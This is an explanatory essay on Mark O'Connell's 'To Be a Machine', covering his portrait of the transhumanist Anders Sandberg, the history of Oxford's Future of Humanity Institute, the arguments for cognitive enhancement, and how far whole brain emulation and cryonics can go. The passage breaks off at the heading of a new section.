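# Mark O'Connell on Anders Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute in "To Be a Machine"

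## Sandberg, the institute and O'Connell before they met

*To Be a Machine* (2017) is a work of reportage by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak memory. O'Connell spent a few years meeting people who hold that view, many of them in the United States. In England he met Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Sandberg had been organising transhumanists for about a decade before he became an Oxford academic, and he continued to call himself a transhumanist afterwards.

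Transhumanism has no official creed, and O'Connell and Sandberg describe it differently. In *What does it mean to be a machine?*, an extract from the book's opening, O'Connell describes a conviction that humans should take charge of their own evolution. He finds a "mechanistic view of human life" underneath it, in which people are devices and have a duty to become better ones. Sandberg's early web page is milder, at least in the line that survives in Voice of the Shuttle's *Science, Technology, & Culture*: humanity should "strive to higher levels, both physically, mentally and socially". The difference matters because O'Connell objects largely to the mechanistic view, which Sandberg's line does not require.

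The movement's projects include cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention or reasoning by drugs, devices or other means. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Cryonics means preserving a body or head at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, which O'Connell visited, offers this service. He wrote in The Irish Times' *Who wants to live forever* that Alcor charged $80,000 for a head and $200,000 for a whole body, which it collected from the customer's life insurance.

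An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Although the subject is catastrophe rather than improvement, the second half of the definition connects it to transhumanism, because anyone who expects people to become far more than they are now will think there is far more to lose. Bostrom wrote as early as 2001 that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might prevent a transhuman future.

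### Transhumanists before Oxford

In the 1990s transhumanism existed mostly on the internet. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online community whose name is a play on "entropy". I Am Transhuman's *Anders Sandberg* credits Sandberg as a co-founder of the Swedish Transhumanist Association in 1996 and of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but describes his web pages as more important than either role. The pages listed the transhumanist material that was online, and newcomers found the movement through them. The Swedish association grew out of a mailing list that Felix Ungman ran, according to *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?*, which Sandberg (1999) posted to another mailing list. Sandberg chaired the association for four years, according to IAI TV's *Anders Sandberg*.

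Voice of the Shuttle, the web directory for humanities scholars that quoted Sandberg's definition, called his site a "remarkable page of futurist science speculation" and filed it under alternative science.

The people involved knew they had this problem. In October 1997 Bostrom announced a website for academic transhumanist work, saying he wanted the subject pursued in a way that was "academically respectable". Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Foundations of Transhumanism*, "We need this a lot". Six years later, the title page of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) listed both Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, as Bostrom's address, and the World Transhumanist Association, as publisher.

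Sandberg was meanwhile training as a scientist. The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* lists a master's degree in computer science at Stockholm University, with a thesis on getting neural networks to recognise gestures, and then a doctorate, from 1997 to 2003, on "Bayesian Attractor Neural Network Models of Memory". An attractor network is a set of simulated neurons that settles into a whole stored pattern when given a fragment of it, so it is a possible model of how a brain recalls things. By the time he argued that a computer could reproduce a mind, Sandberg had spent six years using computers to model memory. After the doctorate he worked on a travelling exhibition about the brain, *Behold the Brain!*, which he wanted to make sense to everyone from kindergarten children to professors.

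### The institute

FHI was funded by James Martin (died 2013), an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who had written more than a hundred books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when the philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that Martin meant to pay for research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he also won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom himself says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave more than £70 million, at that time the largest gift in Oxford's history.

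FHI received less than a fiftieth of the whole gift. Its share began as a three-year grant, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the total with later extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In the early years, this paid the salaries of three researchers besides the director.

Bostrom wanted people who could work without a settled method. He recruited them from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and they did not have to teach. The first big project, the EU-funded ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shared the Oxford team, which covered cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalls that three lasting interests grew out of this work: enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophic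 and existential risk, and how to think well about such uncertain subjects. A 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation led to a technical roadmap in 2008, the same year as a conference and a book on global catastrophic risks.

Several of these people had already been discussing the same questions online for years. Oxford added salaries, and Ough quotes Bostrom on having "a little space" in which to work on big questions full-time. The larger change was that funders and academic referees now had to consider the work. A mailing list can't easily win a research grant from the European Union, and a hobbyist's essay on smarter brains doesn't go to a referee. At Oxford, the topic that a web directory had listed under alternative science became a funded project that had to produce reports.

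In return, the institute had to conform, up to a point. Sandberg writes that staff felt "strongly constrained" to produce papers that were "academically legible", sometimes on less relevant subjects and just to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels. He reasonably counts all this as a drawback. Yet it is hard to see how else the institute would have gained its standing, because a paper that a journal could have rejected carries a kind of weight that a web page does not. Publication suggests that the work is competent, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever upload a mind.

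FHI also seems to have had a higher standing outside Oxford than within it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes an Oxford academic from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". That is one person's impression, but it contrasts with most of the record, which comes largely from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg says his own history of the institute will not be unbiased.

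Around 2010 the institute began to wind down its work on enhancement, having decided that the field would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence. Its ideas spread well beyond Oxford. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had started as a chapter of a book on existential risk, became a bestseller in 2014. In October 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee, less than twenty years after the movement started on a mailing list.

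### Sandberg at the institute

The philosophy faculty interviewed Sandberg in July 2005. He explained some neuroscience to the panel and mentioned that he could build websites. According to Ough, he had a desk at FHI by January 2006. The University of Oxford says he was at the Uehiro Centre until 2007 and then joined FHI as James Martin Research Fellow. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the centre and the institute shared offices and the ENHANCE project.

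He was a researcher on ENHANCE and also ran its public outreach and online presence, according to CSaP's *Dr Anders Sandberg*, much as he had once done for Swedish transhumanism. He and Bostrom wrote the emulation roadmap of 2008 and a 2009 survey of the methods, ethics and regulatory problems of cognitive enhancement. When the institute's focus shifted from enhancement towards AI, he only partly followed, and he continued his research on the ethics of neuroscience. So when O'Connell came to FHI looking for a transhumanist, he found the man who had stayed closest to its first subject.

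Some of Sandberg's work was more practical. From 2013 he was senior researcher on a project with Amlin, a reinsurance company. Insurers all price catastrophes with the same few imperfect models, and Amlin worried that an error in one of them could sink many firms at once, roughly as shared errors had sunk banks in 2008. The collaboration produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015.

Sandberg was open about his transhumanism. IAI TV, introducing him to festival audiences, calls him "an ardent transhumanist" and says he describes himself as an academic jack of all trades. Ough calls him "ebullient and whimsical", in contrast to the very serious Bostrom. He constantly gave talks and interviews, on subjects from love drugs to human extinction. He was close to ideal for a writer who wanted an insider to explain transhumanism.

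### O'Connell's way in

O'Connell came to the subject from literature. He studied English and philosophy at Trinity College Dublin and stayed for a doctorate in English, according to Trinity News' *Transhumanism*. In 2013 he published a study of the novelist John Banville. He also wrote about books for *Slate* and *The Millions*. In *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, he told Gaffney (2017), "I've no real grounding in science at all".

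O'Connell had touched the subject once before, in what he called a "short and frivolous" piece for *Mongrel*, a small Dublin magazine that has since closed. He has given different dates for the piece, ranging from seven to twelve years before the book. In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he traced his interest to a story from the journalist Steve Coll, who had been at a Silicon Valley party with people who got rich early at Google. They were in their early thirties and wondering what to do next, and they told Coll they wanted to stay alive long enough to spend the money.

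O'Connell might not have pursued the subject if he had not become a father. In the opening chapter he is in a Dublin maternity ward, struck by how fragile his newborn son is and reading a newspaper full of massacres. His wife says she might not have had the child if she had known how much she would love him. O'Connell writes that in this period he became obsessed with an idea he had met years earlier, that ageing and death might be problems to fix, like short sight or smallpox. He later told Henderson, in *The best books on Transhumanism*, that writing about the movement had been both a distraction from his fears about mortality and a way of dealing with them.

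O'Connell already accepted half of the case for transhumanism. Early in the book he declares "I am not a transhumanist", but he immediately admits "a basic sympathy with its premise", that human existence as it stands is a poor arrangement. In an interview for Penguin Random House's *Mark O'Connell* he said he shared the movement's "almost childish horror" at growing old and dying, though he accepted neither its methods nor its ideology. The remedy repelled him, and when The Irish Times asked whether he would like to live forever in a computer, he said he would rather be dead, but added that he couldn't quite justify this intellectually.

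O'Connell told The Millions that it had tormented him to lack the grounds to judge whether these ideas were mad. He could say that something felt insane, but he couldn't refute the argument for it. Eventually he decided that a literary sensibility might be what the topic needed. That is partly a convenient conclusion for a literary critic, as he more or less conceded ("slightly self-serving"), but it does describe the book. He is a good witness to how transhumanists talk and what it is like to sit across a table from them, but a much weaker one on whether their technology could work.

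The book is a series of encounters. It begins with the birth and with a manifesto in which the philosopher Max More complains to Mother Nature about how she made humans. A transhumanist meeting in London comes soon after, and O'Connell's conversation with Sandberg is among the early encounters. Elsewhere he tours Alcor, talks to the neuroscientist Randal Koene about uploading, watches robots fall over at a Pentagon competition, stays with people near Pittsburgh who implant electronics under their own skin, and crosses part of America in a coffin-shaped camper van with Zoltan Istvan, who is running for president on a platform of defeating death. Olga Rachello, in The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*, admired how often he traces a belief to a personal brush with death, such as Istvan's near miss with a land mine in Vietnam. Granta published the book in Britain and Doubleday in the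 United States, both in 2017. In April 2018 it won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize from a shortlist of six. Edmund de Waal, who chaired the judges, called it "passionate, entertaining and cogent" in The Irish Times' *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'* (2018).

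## The meetings and the portrait in the book

O'Connell's reporting starts at a meetup of the London Futurists, in a lecture hall at Birkbeck, a University of London college in Bloomsbury. People there were discussing radical changes that they expected would soon alter what it means to be human. O'Connell told Gaffney that this scene comes "at the very beginning of the book". The conversation with Sandberg also comes early, in "An Encounter", the second chapter in Richland Library's list of the book's chapters.

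It is less clear whether Sandberg spoke at Birkbeck, because O'Connell didn't tell Gaffney who the speaker was. Sandberg would have been a natural choice, since he moved in the same circles. In December 2014 the London Futurists met at Birkbeck to review a transhumanist conference in Paris, and The Kurzweil Library's *Transvision review* (2014) lists Sandberg among the names for that conference. But nothing connects the London Futurists' meeting with the one in the book.

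It is also uncertain where the two men talked. In The New Atlantis, Rachello goes "across the pond" from Sandberg to O'Connell's meeting with Randal Koene, which puts the Sandberg conversation in Britain, but she doesn't name a city. She and The Millions both introduce Sandberg by his post at FHI, which could easily suggest that O'Connell interviewed him there, but neither says so. The conversation is at least as likely to have taken place in London as in Oxford.

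The institute comes up again in the book's material on AI risk, part of which O'Connell adapted for Slate. *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (O'Connell, 2017) includes FHI in a list of four organisations, but its interviews take place in Berkeley, with Nate Soares, who had just taken over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Both shared FHI's worries, but neither worked for it. The portrait of Sandberg is therefore best read as a portrait of one transhumanist with an Oxford job rather than a report on the institute at work.

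### The case for cognitive enhancement

The Millions quotes a line from the book in which Sandberg argues that "biomedical cognitive enhancements would facilitate improved acquisition and retention of mental ability", meaning that medicine could help people learn faster and forget less. The wording is stiff, though others describe him as exuberant. Singularity Weblog, a site that interviews futurists, published a conversation with him titled *We Are All Amazingly Stupid, But We Can Get Better*, which is roughly the same argument without the jargon.

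According to Unearned Wisdom's *To Be a Machine Summary*, Sandberg thought that uploading was not close, and that it wouldn't even be desirable for people to move into machines suddenly. He preferred gradual change, beginning with smart drugs and wearable devices. Rachello reports that he called his version of the future a "nice scenario", and that it ended in whole brain emulation. Enhancement is therefore the first stage of a long programme, though someone could accept a better memory without agreeing to leave their body.

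Sandberg makes the same case more cautiously in his academic papers. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he and Bostrom define the term as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". Because this includes external systems, a notebook or a search engine can be a cognitive enhancement, just as a pill can. They immediately add that computing has so far done more than biology to improve people's ability to process information. O'Connell's line mentions only the biomedical kind, which sounds stranger.

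Sandberg and Bostrom's *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* (2006) describes three kinds of drug intervention. Stimulants increase the activity of neurons or release neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Either effect makes the connections between neurons more likely to change, and learning consists of such changes. More specific drugs act on the cholinergic system, which seems to control attention and what gets into memory. The newest target was the step at which a memory becomes permanent, with the aim of learning quickly and keeping some things but not others. This selectivity is sensible, because remembering everything would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

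They were careful about the evidence. They did not claim to know whether people who took these drugs would learn more in ordinary life, although some of the drugs improve scores on particular memory tests. The weak point in the case is therefore empirical, and people can see it without a theory of what human beings are.

Sandberg's ethical case is in an essay on morphological freedom, the claimed right to alter one's own body. The essay began as a talk in 2001 and was reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology that O'Connell quotes. Sandberg derives the right from more familiar rights to one's own body and to pursue happiness in one's own way, which for some people will involve changing the body. He presents it as a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but needn't pay for the change or help with it. It also protects people who refuse changes, so a disabled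 person who does not want a cure can appeal to it just as well as someone who wants a new sense organ.

This fits badly with the duty of self-improvement that O'Connell finds in transhumanism. Sandberg's essay contains no such duty, and under its principle a person who declines every enhancement does nothing wrong. According to Rachello, O'Connell's book presents "morphological freedom" in connection with uploading, as a right to escape the carbon-based body. Sandberg's principle is much broader and more moderate.

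O'Connell could make a better objection. He warns in the opening chapter of *To Be a Machine* that the supposed liberation from biology could turn out to be "a final and total enslavement to technology". A negative right protects people from a government that wants to improve them by force, but it does little to protect them from an employer whose other applicants all take the pill. Nobody forces an applicant to take it, but refusing puts them at a disadvantage. O'Connell is alert to this sort of pressure because he feels it, and his frame of mind is close to that of people who buy smart drugs. He told The Millions that he rejects the idea of the mind as a computer but is "obsessed with notions of productivity", and can't help seeing himself as a rather inefficient mechanism.

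### The priest in the documentary

Before O'Connell met Sandberg, he had seen him in *TechnoCalyps*, a three-part Belgian film by Frank Theys about whether genetics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology are converging on a way to overcome human limits. Thisispaper's *Technocalyps* dates the film to 2006, several years before the two men met. In the passage that Unearned Wisdom quotes, O'Connell describes Sandberg in the film as a "slightly chilling figure making priestly gestures of technological benediction". In person, Sandberg seemed to him older and "less machinelike", and "more fascinatingly human in his desire to be a machine".

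O'Connell's liking for Sandberg in that passage is real, and it comes from correcting an impression he had formed from a film. He tells the reader that the impression didn't last once he met Sandberg. He could have kept the image of the priest, which makes better copy. He later told The Millions that he had wanted to be won over, and that his subjects came to seem "way more human" to him than they had at first. Sandberg seems to have been one of the first people he came to see this way.

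But the compliment is odd, because "less machinelike" is praise only to someone who thinks it is bad to resemble a machine, and the two men disagree about that. O'Connell warms to Sandberg for a trait that Sandberg's programme, as O'Connell understands it, would eventually remove. The last phrase presents the wish itself as the most human thing about Sandberg. This is affectionate, but it also treats Sandberg's position as a symptom, and readers learn that the wish is touching before they learn whether the argument for it is any good.

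Rachello quotes another phrase from the same conversation, in which O'Connell describes Sandberg's hope as a "literal aspiration towards a condition of hardware". This looks like a joke on the Victorian critic Walter Pater's line that all art aspires towards the condition of music. "Hardware" is funnier and colder than "software", but less accurate, because an uploaded mind would be software. The same passage in Unearned Wisdom describes Sandberg as hoping for "the conversion of human minds into software".

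The chapter title may have a similar effect. "An Encounter" is also the title of the second story in James Joyce's *Dubliners*, in which two boys who have skipped school meet a talkative stranger who is pleasant at first and then very disturbing. O'Connell is a Dubliner with a doctorate in English, and a later chapter, "Once Out of Nature", takes its title from Yeats, so the echo is probably deliberate. Joyce's stranger is far more sinister than Sandberg is in O'Connell's account, but a reader who catches the allusion will expect the same person to be both charming and unsettling.

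Other details are weaker evidence of O'Connell's feelings than they look. He calls Sandberg "Anders", which sounds friendly, but in the Slate adaptation he also calls Soares "Nate" and Russell "Stuart". He uses religious language for other people too, giving Soares a "monkish skull", so the priestly image of Sandberg comes partly from the film and partly from O'Connell's own habit. He told The Millions that he saw the connections because, while writing the book, he was also spending time with Catholic priests in Ireland for a project he never published. Unearned Wisdom goes further than O'Connell, calling Sandberg "a religious devotee to technology" in its own words and leaving out the correction.

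### Logical steps, insane conclusion

O'Connell's complaint about the whole movement is easiest to find in his interviews. He told The Millions that nothing he heard was completely illogical and each claim met the ordinary standards of rational argument, but the result was "always completely insane". He called this "magical rationalism" in The Irish Times. In the book's opening chapter, he detects "a whiff of madness" but adds that the madness shows something about what people mean by reason. He connected it with Samuel Beckett, whose characters reason their way into absurdity, and wondered whether noticing it was somehow Irish, but he never worked out how.

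This is a convincing report of what it's like to listen to a transhumanist, but it is incomplete as an objection. A conclusion can sound odd and still be true. O'Connell gave an example when he told The Irish Times that, fifty years earlier, people would have thought it mad to predict that everyone would spend their time in the "semi-imaginary, semi-real realm" of the internet. If a valid argument does have a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, but the oddness of the conclusion doesn't show which.

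A better version of the complaint concerns the length of the argument. A listener who finds each step plausible may be giving it something like a 90 per cent chance of being true. If an argument needs ten such steps, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 35 per cent. The conclusion is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though nobody in the conversation has said anything illogical. On this reading, O'Connell was sensing the accumulated doubt that a step-by-step discussion tends to hide. The complaint works much better against uploading, which needs many things to be true at once, than against a memory drug, which needs few.

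O'Connell told Gaffney that transhumanism can't take root in anyone who doesn't "already think of the human being as a machine", and he thinks this view of people is dangerously narrow because it counts as valuable only what a computer can also do. This is a real objection, but it combines a claim about what minds are with a claim about what is worth having in a life. A person could believe that the brain is a physical mechanism and still care mostly about friendship and music. The case for cognitive enhancement doesn't need either claim, since people who believe in an immaterial soul also drink coffee to help them concentrate in exams.

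His own position makes it hard for him to go further. He told The Irish Times that he was often aware of being "the stupidest person in the room", among people who were more rational than he was and knew more about the technology. He couldn't settle on a view of AI risk. Sometimes he thought the whole idea a "narcissistic fantasy", and at other times he thought he was the deluded one. This is honest, and it limits what his verdict is worth. "Insane" shows how far the conclusion is from what O'Connell can imagine wanting, but not whether Sandberg has made a mistake, and O'Connell mostly doesn't pretend otherwise.

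### Religion, and a room full of men

Religion drew O'Connell to the subject. He told Gaffney that he was fascinated by technology as "a new kind of vector of religious faith", although his own upbringing was barely religious. His favourite parallel is with the Gnostics, early Christian heretics who held that a lesser, evil god had made the body and that the spirit must escape from it. Transhumanists dislike the comparison. O'Connell went to a conference on transhumanism and religion that hardly anyone attended, and was told that the topic was close to taboo. When pressed, his subjects admit the resemblance but say that technology, unlike religion, can deliver.

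The reply is fair as far as it goes, since a wish can be old without being a false hope. O'Connell opens the book with a list of people in myth who tried to escape the human condition and failed. One of them is Daedalus with his wings, yet people now fly. The comparison does give a reason for someone else to check the evidence, because a person who badly wants to escape death will be tempted to judge it kindly.

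The Gnostic parallel also fits Sandberg only in part. He wants to upload his mind and leave his body behind, but he starts with pills and wearables, and a man who regarded his body as a prison would have little reason to improve its memory.

New Statesman (2017) traced the movement to a more recent source, the Russian cosmists. They had published a manifesto nearly a century before February 2014, when a group of transhumanists stood outside Google with a placard reading "Google, please, solve death". O'Connell retells that protest, which its reporters had billed as the first transhumanist street action. The reviewer commented that "History continues by being forgotten". Cosmism is arguably closer to transhumanism than Gnosticism is, because the cosmists also expected science to achieve their aims.

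At Birkbeck, O'Connell looked around during the talk of imminent change and realised that it could have been any time in the last 200 years, "because the room was just full of men". Partway through the research he noticed that he had not interviewed any women, so he looked for some and found several, including Natasha Vita-More, who chaired the organisation Humanity+. Later he noticed that the readers who responded most strongly to the book were mostly men too, and he told Gaffney, with a lot of hedging, that there might be something peculiarly male about this extreme kind of rationalism.

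The sex of an audience may well affect which improvements seem urgent, though not whether a drug improves memory. O'Connell sees a tendency in transhumanist pictures of the future to do away with childbirth, and a group with more mothers might have argued about that for longer. But he offers this as an impression from one room and some festival audiences, and it is not evidence about Sandberg in particular.

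### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the method. Marcelo Gleiser, in an NPR review carried by Michigan Public (2017), called the book "outstanding" and thought travelling among transhumanists was the best possible way to approach them. VICE, in *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*, thought the book was at its best in its "funny and sympathetic portraits". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell* noted that each chapter follows the same pattern, moving from an anecdote to a profile and then to a parallel between the subject's thinking and O'Connell's own. The shift from a chilling Sandberg to a human one fits this pattern closely enough that a sceptical reader may wonder how much of it O'Connell constructed.

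The harshest review, a 2018 blog post also called *To Be a Machine*, calls the book a "hatchet job" on soft targets. That seems wrong about the tone. O'Connell teases Zoltan Istvan more than he does Sandberg, yet Istvan reviewed the book favourably on Amazon and said he knew of no other prominent outsider who had done so much research on the movement. The blogger has a stronger point in saying that O'Connell cares more about potted biographies than about the gap between present science and what his subjects hope for. O'Reilly, in a review also titled *To Be a Machine*, likewise found that O'Connell examines motives and beliefs but not the rigour of the science.

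In *Thinking Machines* (Dublin Review of Books, 2017), Matthew Parkinson-Bennett praised the portraits but kept wanting O'Connell to "dig deeper into the philosophical and especially the ethical questions". The case for enhancement lacks that depth. Sandberg had published arguments on the ethics of enhancement, and a reader who knew them could have asked him about the job applicant who doesn't want the pill. Parkinson-Bennett also describes the typical transhumanist as humourless and free of irony, which is hard to square with the whimsical Sandberg whom Ough and others describe. Rachello made a subtler criticism, that the book needed more on the human being as something other than an animal or a machine. Those are more or less the only two categories O'Connell has when he finds Sandberg "less machinelike".

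The New Republic put Sandberg among the subjects who "specialize in the hypothetical". That fits his work on uploading, but it is unfair because he also worked on how insurers misjudge catastrophes. The mistake is understandable, since the book gives him little room. O'Connell joined Istvan on a road trip across America, but with Sandberg he only had a conversation. McFarlane (2017), reviewing the book for the BMJ's medical humanities blog, felt rather like a stranger at a party, meeting one person after another, and found O'Connell warmest and funniest when he stayed with a single subject.

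## Uploading as Sandberg proposed it and as O'Connell saw it

Sandberg had made the case for uploading nine years before O'Connell's book, in far more detail than one conversation allows. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to work out what uploading would require. Their report came from FHI's 2007 workshop, which deliberately left out ethics, personal identity and the theory of mind. Most of O'Connell's objections concern those subjects, so the report answers few of them directly.

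### From brain tissue to software

Sandberg and Bostrom thought uploading would most likely start with a dead brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's experts wanted a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. Scanning a living brain without destroying it looked much harder.

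Software then turns the images into a model. It corrects distortions, follows each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each part behaves. The last step is the hard part, because an electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse much better than its chemistry.

Finally, a computer runs the model by updating every neuron from moment to moment. The plan includes a simulated body, which turns nerve signals into movement and sends sensations back, and a simulated environment for the body to move in. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers could already simulate a realistic human body, though they warned that a new emulation might need time to learn to use it.

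Uploading doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. Someone copying out a book in a language they can't read needs to tell letters from stains, but doesn't need to know what the sentences mean. Similarly, the modellers need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

Uploading also requires knowing how finely to model the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume what they call scale separation, which means that below some level, fine detail stops mattering to the behaviour of the whole. This is true of a computer's logic, which anyone can copy without modelling the electrons in the chips, but not of turbulent water, where small disturbances can grow until they change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the project will fail if brains are like turbulence.

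Their scale has eleven levels, from broad mental functions at the top to quantum physics at the bottom. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected the right answer to lie between levels 4 and 6. The estimates for a human brain are:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
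| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these estimates "quite debatable". For level 4, they assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each, and a thousand updates a second, which multiplies to 10¹⁹, ten times the total they give. They reckon that computing takes only about five years to improve by a factor of ten.

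### A fast enough computer

When the report came out, the supercomputer Roadrunner had just reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 2024, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on the standard speed test, a thousand times as many. That is fast enough for a human brain at level 4 if the report's printed total is right, but about six times too slow if the result of multiplying its figures is right instead. On the slower of the report's two computing trends, a billion-dollar project would have reached the printed total in about 2023, so the forecast of computing power has held up well.

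But nobody has emulated a human brain, and El Capitan doesn't have enough memory to do it even at level 4, which needs 8,000 terabytes. It has between five and six thousand. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, memory and the speed at which data moves between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. Level 4 may also be too coarse. Emulation at level 5 would take roughly 6,000 El Capitans, and at level 6 about six million.

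Even a perfect machine would have no copy of a human brain to run, because no one has a complete wiring map of one. The same announcement describes simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the size of a human brain, with simplified biology, but without such a map they are not copies of anyone's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the whole field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and they thank Sandberg among the experts they consulted. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. No one had yet recorded the activity of an entire brain, in any animal, at the level of single cells.

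### Worm, fly and mouse

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best evidence that speed is not the problem. It has 302 neurons and about 6,200 synapses, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report, and an ordinary laptop could handle a network that size. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025).

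A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or what a signal does when it arrives. The volunteers of OpenWorm, a project to build a digital worm, worked largely with data from dead animals. Dalrymple wanted to switch neurons on and off with light in living worms, thousands of times, and record what happened, but he abandoned the project. Current models combine the wiring with a simulated body and reproduce specific behaviours, but not everything a worm does. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a 2026 article in The Transmitter by a group of neuroscientists, still recommended the worm for "a first actual attempt" at building a whole brain from its molecules up.

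Work on the fruit fly has gone better than this record would suggest. Researchers have mapped an entire adult brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a separate group turned the map into a running model. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes the model's neurons as "leaky integrate and fire" units. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. This is the simplest form of level 4. The model reproduces the known activity of some circuits, which suggests that a brain's structure reveals a good deal about its function. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed this point among the main uncertainties in their roadmap.

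The fly model had no body, though, so it could not walk or fly. It also wasn't a copy of an individual's mind. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a good test of that for invertebrates, which is to train the animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. The work on the fly model did not include such a test.

Researchers have a wiring diagram for only a piece of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a "functional wiring diagram" of part of the visual cortex, which combines a map of the connections with recordings of the neurons' activity in the living mouse. The piece is about a cubic millimetre, and a whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large, with some 70 million neurons. Researchers can use the diagram to see how cells that respond to similar images connect to each other, but no one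 can use it to simulate a working mouse.

Mapping a whole mouse brain would be expensive mainly because people would have to correct the software's tracing errors. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years, while the corrections would cost another $7–21 billion. Better AI could sharply reduce the cost of corrections, so that figure may soon be out of date. It would help less with the shortage of recordings from living brains, because someone still has to do the experiments.

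### Gradual change and a ticket to the future

Against this background, Sandberg sounds cautious. He thought uploading was not near and should come only after drugs and wearable devices. In The Independent's *Against the Grain* he described himself as "pretty optimistic" that uploading would come, but only "one day". He and Bostrom were a little more definite in the roadmap. If level 5 was detailed enough, they expected human emulation to be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals ten to twenty years earlier.

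Going slowly has the advantage that people can try each step and stop if they dislike it. O'Connell had tried the first one. He said in Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?* that he took a smart drug called Ciltep, made partly from artichoke extract, and became fairly convinced that it helped him focus, though he thought this was probably a placebo effect.

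Society could approach uploading gradually, through drugs and devices, but the roadmap's method would still be sudden for each person who underwent it, because it starts by slicing up a dead brain. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss replacing a living brain bit by bit, but that would need technology much further off than better microscopes.

Sandberg has also prepared for the possibility that he dies first. He has signed up with Alcor for cryonics and pays for it through life insurance, a decision he explained again in Synapse's *I have signed up to be frozen* (2024). In V&A's *Cryonics*, he says of the insurance payments, "I am buying a ticket to the future". He wears Alcor's medical tags, and Voxweb's *A remedy against dying* gives the wording on his pendant, which forbids embalming and autopsy and refers the reader to a "biostasis protocol" on the back.

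Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, introduced Sandberg as someone who thought the technology for immortality might be just around the corner. That is much bolder than "not near", but the wording is theirs and they were discussing life extension in general. Cryonic preservation would also be less useful to Sandberg if he expected to live to see uploading.

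Cryonics and uploading fit together because the roadmap's scanner needs a brain whose structure has survived, not a living one. Voxweb reports that cryonicists celebrated in February 2016, when Californian researchers "succeeded in reviving the brain of a rabbit", but the researchers didn't revive it. They had filled the brain with a chemical fixative before cooling it, and found its fine structure intact after rewarming. The fixative leaves the tissue permanently dead, so a brain preserved this way could never wake up, but someone could still slice and scan it. The result was therefore encouraging for uploading but offered almost no encouragement for revival. It is also weak evidence about Alcor's patients, whose brains may go without oxygen for some time before the cooling starts.

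### The computer metaphor

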